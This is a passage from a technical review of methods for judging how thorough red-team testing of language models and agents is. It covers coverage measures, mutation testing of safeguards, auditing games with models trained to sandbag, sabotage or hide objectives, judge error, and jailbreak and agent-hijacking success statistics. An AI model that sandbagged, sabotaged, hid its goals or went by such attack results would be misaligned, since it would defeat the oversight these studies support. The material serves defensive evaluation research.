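| Method | Texts that caused a classification error |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
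| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three measures together found 29% more. They took less than five minutes to run on the classification tasks but more than two hours on the generation tasks.

Ren and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or prompt injections, so the 0.3-point difference may not hold for those attacks. Neither study ran the equivalent experiment for jailbreaks, which would compare successful and failed jailbreaks built from the same templates. Both studies used only text, so they provide no evidence about images or audio.

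### From activation to fault

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) restates the argument for neuron coverage, which is an analogy with code. Running more statements makes a test more likely to reach a faulty one. Similarly, a newly activated neuron is taken as a sign of new behaviour, which may reveal a new fault. This assumes that each neuron has its own function, as a statement does.

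Pei and colleagues found some support for that assumption. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46. Activation therefore depends on what the image shows, but this doesn't prove that each neuron follows one rule. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that testers can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

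In a language model, testers also have to decide where to measure activation, since a neuron has a separate value for each token (a word or part of a word). Zhou and colleagues used the value at the last token of the prompt, while Ren and colleagues averaged over the whole text. If a neuron activates at 0.9 on one token of a 100-token email and at zero on the rest, its average is 0.009. With averaging, a short instruction planted in a long email could therefore activate a neuron strongly without the neuron counting as covered.

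New activation often occurs without new behaviour. In Ren and colleagues' study, coverage rose with changed texts that the models still classified correctly.

A test can raise neuron coverage by triggering new behaviour that is not a fault. Plainly harmful requests raised coverage in Llama-2's attention layers by 10.4%, compared with 3.2% for paraphrases. Safety training teaches Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal differs from an ordinary answer but is not a failure.

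Faults can also appear without new activation. Ma and colleagues tested three digit classifiers with 10,000 images from an attack they call arguably the most effective, and strong activation coverage did not change on two of them. Once coverage reaches 100%, no later failure can raise it. BERT reached 100% on ordinary text with a threshold of 0.25.

Because of these gaps, neuron coverage cannot show that a campaign is complete. Testers could reach high neuron coverage by having the office assistant summarise varied, harmless emails, without ever attacking its invoice tool. The measure is more promising for removing near-duplicate prompts and choosing which attack to develop next, where a wrong choice wastes only some testing time.

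### Neurons linked to safety

A tester with access to the model can also monitor only the neurons that seem to matter for safety. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan et al., 2026), for example, guides automated tests with a small set of neurons linked to recognizing harmful requests. This signal can help rank attacks the model has refused, which all look the same to a tester who sees only the replies. It doesn't measure coverage, because it scores one prompt at a time and doesn't show how many kinds of attack the team has tried.

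### Testing without access to the weights

An outside evaluator who can only send inputs and read replies can't calculate any of these measures or check the developer's reported figures. The evaluator could run the same prompts on an open model, but the result would describe that model's neurons, which have no fixed correspondence to the closed model's.

An open model may still help remove repetitive prompts before the evaluator tests the closed model. Zhou and colleagues found that a coverage-based filter flagged between 73% and 92% of paraphrases as redundant, depending on the model. They did not test whether prompts selected using one model work well on another.

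The evaluator can also ask the developer to run the prompts and report the coverage. The report would need to include the layers and the point in the text where the developer measured activation, as well as the threshold, since Zhou and colleagues used thresholds from 0.1 to 50 for their four models. It should also give the coverage of an equal number of ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts reach 94% and the attack prompts reach 95%, the 95% shows very little about how thorough the attacks were.

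## Mutation testing with planted faults

A campaign can activate nearly every neuron and attack every tool without anyone noticing the failures it causes. Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect such failures. Testers plant faults in copies of a system, run the tests on each copy, and count how many faults the tests detect.

Red teams also use "mutation" to mean repeatedly altering attack prompts to search for failures in a fixed system, as tools such as VeriGrey do. Mutation testing instead changes the system and keeps the tests fixed, so it evaluates the tests.

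### Mutants, kills and the mutation score

Each faulty copy is a mutant and normally contains one small change. A mutation operator is a rule for making such changes, for example "replace > with ≥". A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

Suppose the office assistant's invoice tool refuses any amount above €10,000, and a mutant also refuses exactly €10,000. Tests with €480 and €20,000 give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives even though both tests run the changed line. A test with exactly €10,000 kills it. Killing a mutant is harder than covering the statement it changes, because the test must run that statement and also give a different result on the mutant than on the original.

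Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If the tool handles only whole cents, refusing €10,000.01 or more is the same rule as refusing anything above €10,000. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so testers leave it out of the score:

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants).

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to make a judgement, and mistakes change the score.

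Mutation scores can be high for ordinary code. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that human-written tests killed 88.3% of the mutants of 82 small Python components, while tests written by language models killed 90.2% to 96.2%.

### Small faults as stand-ins for large ones

Real faults often involve more than one changed symbol. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, who introduced mutation analysis in *Hints on test data selection* (1978), argued that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple faults will also detect most complex ones. This coupling hypothesis is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence.

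According to *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), a 2014 study by Just and colleagues showed that the mutation score is a useful proxy for detecting real faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues' experiment with 231 real faults also supports this, since adding tests that targeted planted faults still helped after there was no more coverage to gain.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that mutation operators based on fixed rules often fail to capture the diversity of real faults. A test suite can then score well while missing every kind of fault that the operators don't imitate.

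One remedy is to plant faults of the specific kind that testers worry about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for privacy. A language model reads about a past privacy bug and writes a similar one into a piece of Android code. If the existing tests miss the new bug, the model tries to write a test that catches it.

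In late 2024, Meta ran the system on 10,795 code components. It produced 9,095 mutants that survived the existing tests, classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent, and generated 571 new tests. A team guided only by line coverage would have discarded 277 of those tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests in trial sessions but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, so faults written to target privacy often led to tests of something else.

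Equivalent mutants were common, and a language model working alone recognised only 47% of them. Simple preprocessing raised this to 96%.

### Breaking a multi-agent workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied mutation testing to multi-agent workflows. In their main example, a triage agent passes airline customers either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats. A specification lists the handoffs between agents and the tools each agent may or must not use. Each of the fourteen mutation operators, grouped into four families, makes one change to this specification or to a tool's behaviour.

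| Family | Operators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | remove, redirect, reverse or add a handoff | customers never reach the question-answering agent |
| Allowed tools | remove, redirect or rename a permitted tool, or make a tool fail | the lookup tool returns an error |
| Restrictions | relax, remove or tighten a ban | the question-answering agent may change seats |
| Agents and instructions | remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or delete an agent's instructions | an agent works without its instructions |

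Many of these faults don't change the final answer. For example, a customer who asks about baggage gets the same reply even if the agent has gained the power to change seats. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore use three definitions of a kill. Under the structural criterion, a test kills a mutant if the mutant differs from the original agent in which tools it calls, which handoffs it makes or which restricted calls it attempts. Under the outcome criterion, the mutant must differ in the order of its steps, or in whether it completes the task or says it can't. Under the safety criterion, the mutant must successfully make a tool call that the original specification forbids.

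The experiment used ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and run on GPT-4.1-mini. The workflows contained 49 agents and 47 tools. The operators generated 1,873 mutants, which a limit on the number per operator reduced to 1,084. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs, including three repeats of each test, with a majority vote deciding the result.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote one test for each agent, permitted tool, handoff and ban in a workflow. Of the 403 tests, 248 probed bans. They compared the full set with three smaller suites. A developer-style suite covered the part of the workflow within two handoffs of the starting agent, a random suite contained a tenth of the tests, and a task-success suite had, for each agent, one test for reaching it and one for using a tool it was permitted to use.

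| Suite | Structure (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| All 403 tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smaller suites did worst on safety. A weakened ban is visible only when an agent tries to use the forbidden tool, and these suites rarely prompted an agent to try. Red teams have an advantage because they deliberately ask for forbidden actions.

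The full suite had to score 1.000 in the last row because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as killable only if at least one of the 403 tests killed it. This rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants under the structural criterion. Inozemtseva and Holmes took a similar shortcut by treating any fault that the developers' full suite missed as undetectable.

The gap between the full suite and the others is also partly due to size. In the airline workflow, the full suite has 13 tests, the task-success suite has five and the random suite has about one. A comparison at equal size would show how much the choice of tests matters. The smaller suites imitate common testing habits, so real developers' suites could score quite differently.

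### Which workflow faults the tests missed

The next table gives scores under the outcome criterion for five of the fourteen operators.

| Planted fault | Developer-style | Task success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent removed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.789 |
| Tool made to fail | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.113 |
| Ban relaxed | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Instructions deleted | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.270 |
| Ban removed | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

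The operator that removes a ban had the lowest scores of all fourteen for the developer-style and task-success suites, but it is unclear how serious this fault is. Relaxing a ban moves the tool to the agent's permitted list, whereas removing one deletes the entry without granting permission, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh say the tool then stays uncallable. None of these mutants could be killed under the safety criterion. Yet Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain the low scores by claiming that an agent seldom takes a forbidden action even once it is allowed, which assumes that the tool has become callable.

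If the tool stays unreachable, missing the fault does little harm. Relaxed bans are better evidence of a safety problem because they let forbidden calls through. The best of the smaller suites still missed 38% of the relaxed bans.

### Changing prompts, models and context

AgentAssay, the framework for checking whether an agent has got worse, has twelve operators that change other parts of an agent. Four alter its prompt, for example by deleting an instruction. Three alter its tools, two replace its model, and three change the material it reads by shortening it, reordering it or adding noise.

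Not all of these changes are faults. Replacing "summarize" with "condense" in a prompt should not change how a good agent behaves, so a surviving mutant may mean that the agent is working correctly. Pooling such changes with deleted instructions makes the mutation score hard to interpret.

An agent's results also vary between runs of the same version. Bhardwaj therefore counts a mutant as killed only if the test's verdict changes or its results differ by more than chance would explain. If repeated trials find no significant difference, the mutant is presumed equivalent to the original and excluded from the mutation score's denominator, so missing a subtle fault can raise the score.

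Bhardwaj also gives a formula that links the score to real faults. If a suite has a mutation score of at least τ, and a change to the agent makes its behaviour worse by δ, then

chance of detecting the change ≥ τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ₀ depends on the average effect of one planted fault. For a score of 0.7 and a change with δ = δ₀, the chance is at least 0.7 × 0.63, or 44%. The proof assumes the coupling hypothesis, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated it at scale for agents. The published experiments report no mutation scores, so they don't test the formula either.

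### Planting faults in the office assistant

A red team can plant faults in copies of the safeguards it is testing. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and an attack kills it if the attack works on the mutant and fails on the original. For the office assistant, one fault could make the filter for injected instructions skip text in images. Another could pass audio transcripts to the model unchecked, and a third could remove the confirmation before a payment.

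Suppose the team plants 20 faults. Three are equivalent, including a disabled filter for web audio in an assistant that never plays web audio. The campaign catches 12 of the other 17, so its mutation score is 12/17, or 71%.

| Location of the fault | Planted | Equivalent | Caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5/5 |
| Image handling | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Audio handling | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
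| Permissions and confirmations | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 12 | 12/17 |

The campaign missed four of the six detectable faults in image and audio handling, a weakness that the total doesn't show. If the team had planted faults only in the text filters, it would have reported a score of 100%.

The score also depends on which mutants the team calls equivalent. Counting all 20 gives 12/20, or 60%. Excluding the three that are truly equivalent gives 12/17, or about 71%. Wrongly excluding two of the other five survivors as well raises the score to 12/15, or 80%, and excluding all five raises it to 100%.

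Some mutants take many attempts to detect, as the 5% weakness in the invoice tool did. Running the earlier 24-test plan 60 times on the original and on all 20 mutants would take 30,240 runs. The team can reduce that number by running only the tests that involve the changed part, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh did, but it may then miss effects elsewhere.

Overlapping safeguards can also make the result depend on how the team defines a kill. An instruction in an image may get past the broken filter and prompt a payment request, which the confirmation step then stops. The attack kills this mutant if a payment request is enough, but not if money has to move. The team therefore has to log what each safeguard did as well as the final result.

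The coupling hypothesis can fail when safeguards overlap. Suppose two filters catch the same injected instructions. Removing either filter changes no outcome, so each mutant looks equivalent to the original system, but removing both lets the attack through. Tests that kill every detectable single fault may still miss this double fault. Planting every pair of the 20 faults would add 190 mutants, so a team would probably start with pairs of safeguards meant to stop the same attack.

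Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tested the safeguards of a real project with planted faults. AI agents had written software for checking the answers of automated reasoning programs, and a set of gates was supposed to stop false results and tampering. Philipp planted 61 faults in six classes, and the gates stopped 47 (77%). However, 39 of the faults belonged to one class, and the gates stopped all of those. They stopped only eight of the other 22 (36%).

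After repairs, the gates stopped all 61 planted defects. Philipp warns that the repairs were written for those defects and may not stop the next variant. In one class of defect, two variants had already got past a first repair. Planted defects also can't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

Researchers can also plant a fault in the model itself by training it to behave badly in a particular way. They call the result a model organism. In an auditing game, auditors, who may be people or AI agents, try to find the flaw without knowing what it is. The game works as a mutation test, with the trained model as the mutant and the auditors as the tests.

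In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Human teams can do such an exercise only once, because they know the answer afterwards. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) then introduced AI auditors, which can repeat it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models. They used two methods to train each of 14 flaws, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, into a model, and then two methods to train the resulting models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

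Two other exercises included models without the flaw. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to find two models trained to hide their abilities during tests among three benign ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign ones.

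| Exercise | Auditors | Planted flaws found | Benign models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden objective | four human teams | by three of the four teams | none included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | one human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | a person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | an AI agent with chat only | in 35.5% of runs | none included |
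| Sheshadri and colleagues | the same agent with the best tool | in 58.0% of runs | none included |

The last column matters because an auditor who flags every model has a perfect detection rate. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the auditors found half the planted flaws but classified only one of the five models correctly. In a second phase, when they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

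An average detection rate can also hide large differences between flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, using chat alone, found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. The overall rates were similar, at 35.5% and 30.9%, so a team comparing only the averages would miss that the two methods were good at finding different flaws.

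In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the AI agent working alone reported only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. But the agent lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations per model, and the human auditor found it by reading the most suspicious ones. The tests had therefore exercised all three planted faults, but the agent's final report missed two. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the perfect result is only weak evidence about models that hide their aims.

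Newer methods try to expose a flaw without finding the input that triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this by briefly retraining a model on a small, fixed dataset. The method detected planted behaviours in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Do planted faults predict natural ones?

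In *AuditBench*, the detection rate depended heavily on how researchers had planted the flaw, so it did not measure the auditor's skill alone. Averaged over the different tools, the agent found 51.3% of flaws in the easiest type of model and 22.2% in the hardest. The easiest models had learned their flaw from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing it.

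Some of that difference could come from flaws that show up more often in one type of model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with each method. They then tried to recover the quirks with four tools that inspect a model's internals.

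The tools still did much better on some versions than on others. Quirks added by changing data in the model's original training, the most realistic method, were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards. Quirks picked up by training on another model's answers were generally much harder still. A tool that performs well on conventional planted flaws may therefore do worse on natural ones. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the experiment tested inspection tools rather than red-team attacks, so the size of the effect may differ in a real campaign.

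Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same quirk 71% of the time, but one chatted normally while the other repeated itself. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, one inspection tool recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so damage seems to have made the quirk harder for that tool to find. Other side effects, such as traces of the training topic in the model's activations, make a flaw easier to find.

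Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so researchers can't simply correct for a known bias. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues see reasons for both possibilities. A model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about doing so, which removes one source of evidence, but its hidden abilities may be easier to bring out than those of a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

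For ordinary software, researchers could check mutation scores against real bugs. A similar study of red teaming would score several campaigns of equal size on planted faults, then check which had found more of the failures that emerged after release. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The nearest evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who found that developers' tests missed most faults planted in the code around agents' models, and that new tests for the neglected code exposed real bugs. This fits the premise that tests that miss planted faults also miss real ones, but it doesn't show that suites with higher mutation scores miss fewer real bugs.

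Surviving mutants are useful even without that evidence. If switching off the office assistant's image filter changes none of the campaign's results, the campaign gives no reason to think the filter works, and the team knows which attack to write next. Killing that mutant would show only that the team can notice a missing filter, and a working filter could still let through an instruction written in a way it doesn't recognise.

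## When a failed attack counts as a test

Most attacks on a well-defended system fail. Under coverage by attempt, a team ticks off an item after a single attack, even if it fails. But a failed attack doesn't always mean that the system resisted. The judge may have missed a success, the team may have stopped trying too soon, or the attacker may have been too weak to exploit a real flaw. The team should rule out all three before ticking off an item it has attacked without success.

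### Whether the judge would have noticed a success

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these mistakes distort an attack success rate. Let a be the true success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the judge reports a rate of

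sa + f(1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the success rate measured from its labels is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures as successes, while on the second the figures are 76% and 16%. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, they recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

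For an item with no recorded success, the only judging mistake that matters is a missed success, and judges differ widely in how many they miss. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had produced under one attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the answers as successful attacks. The table shows four of the judges.

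| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The HarmBench classifier, which comes with a widely used set of harmful requests, raised the fewest false alarms of the four but missed almost half the successful attacks. A team that wants to avoid overstating how often its attacks succeed might prefer it, but it is a poor choice for confirming that an attack failed.

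The choice of judge also changed whether Llama-2 or Llama-3 appeared more vulnerable. Llama-2 did under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), and Llama-3 did under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%), though only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, and OpenAI Moderation had flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

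Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. One person's labels are an imperfect reference, and the models are old, so the exact error rates may not hold for current systems.

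*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels across several attacks and models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The result is good evidence that judges raise false alarms under attack, but it doesn't measure how many successful attacks they miss among all the answers in a campaign.

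### Checking what an agent did

A judge who reads only an agent's final reply can miss a successful attack, such as the office assistant sharing a confidential file in the earlier example. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a large public red-teaming competition, warns that an agent can carry out a planted instruction without any sign of it in its final reply.

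An agent can also accept a harmful request and then not carry it out. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in isolated environments and judged each attack by the tool calls and file changes it caused. The table gives results for three agents that received risky code with a direct request to run it.

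| Agent | Refused | Neither refused nor carried out | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter with CodeLlama 7B | 32.1% | 62.1% | 5.7% |
| CodeAct with GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 28.8% | 13.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 1.9% | 69.8% |

A judge that counts everything except a refusal as a success would report 68% for the first agent, about twelve times the true figure, and 72% for Claude Code, which is nearly right. It would therefore make two very different agents look almost equally vulnerable.

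Ge and colleagues attribute many of the cases in the middle column to limited ability, since the agent tried the task and failed, so the column is not evidence of resistance either. When they presented the same operations as routine engineering work and adjusted the requests after failures, the CodeLlama agent carried out 62.4% of them. A team should therefore record refusals separately from unfinished attempts, because a more capable model could complete the latter. Ge and colleagues also report a 29-point gap between refusals and harmful actions on code tasks, but this is harder to interpret because the refusals come from direct requests and the actions from reworded ones.

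Judging is harder when the output is speech or an image, because searches for refusal phrases and many safety classifiers need text. A judge that reads a transcript misses the same cues as a model that reads one, and a written description of an image can leave out a forged signature on an invoice. Losses from conversion and judging compound. If transcripts preserve the harmful part of 90% of harmful recordings, and the judge recognises 80% of those, it catches only 72% of the harmful recordings. A person should review a sample of the original outputs, including ones the judge passed as harmless.

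Much of this difficulty disappears when the harm is an action. If a recording gets the office assistant to pay a false invoice, the payment appears in the log just as it would after a typed attack. But the log doesn't help if the assistant reads a confidential file aloud to the wrong person, because the harm is in what the assistant says.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of success on every try, and the tries are independent. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

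(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an attack fails n times without a success, a team can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures, for example, the limit is about 1%. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small success rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

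An attacker may try more often than the red team did. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the team must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.051/N, which takes roughly 58N attempts with no successes. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,000 failed attempts on a single item.

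Few teams could do this for each of the office assistant's paths, so limiting the attacker's tries may be more practical. If the assistant blocked a sender after five attempts, 300 failures would meet the same standard, provided the attacker couldn't switch to another address.

If the judge recognises only a share s of successes, the chance of a recorded success on each try falls from p to sp, and the upper limit on p after n apparent failures rises to 3/(sn). At the rate Llama Guard 3 recognised successes in Wan and colleagues' experiment, 300 apparent failures give a limit of about 1.1%. At OpenAI Moderation's rate, the limit is 3.7%. These figures assume that the judge misses the kind of success being tested for as often as it missed those in the experiment. If the judge can never recognise that kind of success, more tries will not help.

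The tries also have to represent the attacks the team wants to rule out. Repeating one text 300 times limits the estimated success rate for that text only, while spreading the tries over many texts can hide one that works. Suppose a team runs 30 texts ten times each, and one works 20% of the time while the others never work. The average success rate is 0.7%, and there is an 11% chance that all 300 tries fail, even though an attacker who finds the working text will succeed about once in every five tries.

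Bhardwaj's AgentAssay gives one of three verdicts, because a simple pass or fail can't show how much evidence a team has. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate and compares it with a required minimum. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials, so the verdict is a pass only if the lower end of the interval is at least 85%.

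| Trials | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 79% | inconclusive |
| 100 | about 83% | inconclusive |
| 200 | just over 85% | pass |

The observed pass rate is 90% in every row, so only the amount of evidence changes the verdict.

A red team can use the same rule by counting each repelled attack as a pass. If the office assistant must repel at least 99% of attacks on an item, 60 failed attacks with no successes are inconclusive. The assistant needs 381 failed attacks with no successes to pass, more than the rule of three suggests, mainly because AgentAssay's interval allows for error in both directions. Three successes in 60 attacks are enough for it to fail. Even one confirmed false payment reveals a fault, however, and waiting for a verdict shouldn't delay the repair.

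### Success within N attempts

Attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack could produce 392 answers per request, and the second only one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, they sent plain requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each and recorded success on 83% of them, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Their judge differed slightly from that study's, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

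Repeating an attack doesn't help equally on every task. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports trying attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, 25 tries would have raised the rate to almost 100%. The rate reached only 80%, so some attacks were much less likely to succeed than others.

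SABER, a method for predicting success over many tries, takes account of such differences. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own success rate θ, and that these rates follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with a shape set by two numbers, α and β. For one request, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the distribution gives, for large N,

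success within N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number α sets how quickly the remaining resistance disappears. Feng, Liu and colleagues get their best predictions by starting from the success rate R(n) already measured with n tries:

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) (n/N)^α.

Suppose attacks have succeeded on half of all requests within 100 tries, and α is 0.3. Ten times as many tries multiply the share of requests with no successful attack by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That share falls to 25%, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 tries is 75%.

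Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that assumes each request's observed rate is its true rate was off by 12.04 points. That method treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed, which is the same mistake a team makes when it checks off an item too early. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of about six points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% measured).

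The number of tries can also change which attack looks better, so a team that compares attacks after a single try may pick the weaker one for a long campaign. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker.

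SABER predicts what the judge will report, so its predictions depend on the choice of judge. With the random-change attack and 1,000 tries, Llama-3.1-8B was about five points more vulnerable than GPT-4.1-mini according to one judge, but 0.6 points less vulnerable according to the other. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, will also almost certainly report at least one success within 1,000 tries on a system that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this problem in attacks that generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest.

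SABER is less helpful for an item with no successes, because its fitting procedure then has no unique solution for α and β. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the success rate in that case. SABER's formula also implies that, for every system, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. That may be reasonable for a model's refusals, but not for a control that no wording can bypass, such as denying the software permission to make payments.

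### Whether the attacker was strong enough

Even 1,000 tries reveal little if the attacker could never have succeeded. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to take part would not affect the results. Each pair used four jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The researchers measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

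More capable models were better attackers. For most targets, success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues convert each test score x to ln(x/(1 − x)) and define the capability gap g as the attacker's value minus the target's. Their typical curve for a success rate r is

ln(r/(1 − r)) = 1.73g − 0.79.

Against a target that scores 50%, this predicts a success rate of 51% for an attacker that scores 62%, 31% for one that also scores 50%, and 9% for one that scores 30%. The target is equally safe in all three cases. A team that used only the weakest attacker would report a much lower rate because of that attacker's limitations.

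Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability scores, probably because of their safety training, but later Llama models did not. General test scores are a crude measure of skill at attacking, since training a weak model specifically for jailbreaks might make it a much better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red teams will become less effective as models overtake them. That prediction assumes the four methods represent how people attack, but people can carry a new trick from one task to the next.

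CAISI's January 2025 report gives an early example of how much an agent's measured robustness can depend on the attacker. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 had looked robust on AgentDojo, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks from the same environment. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

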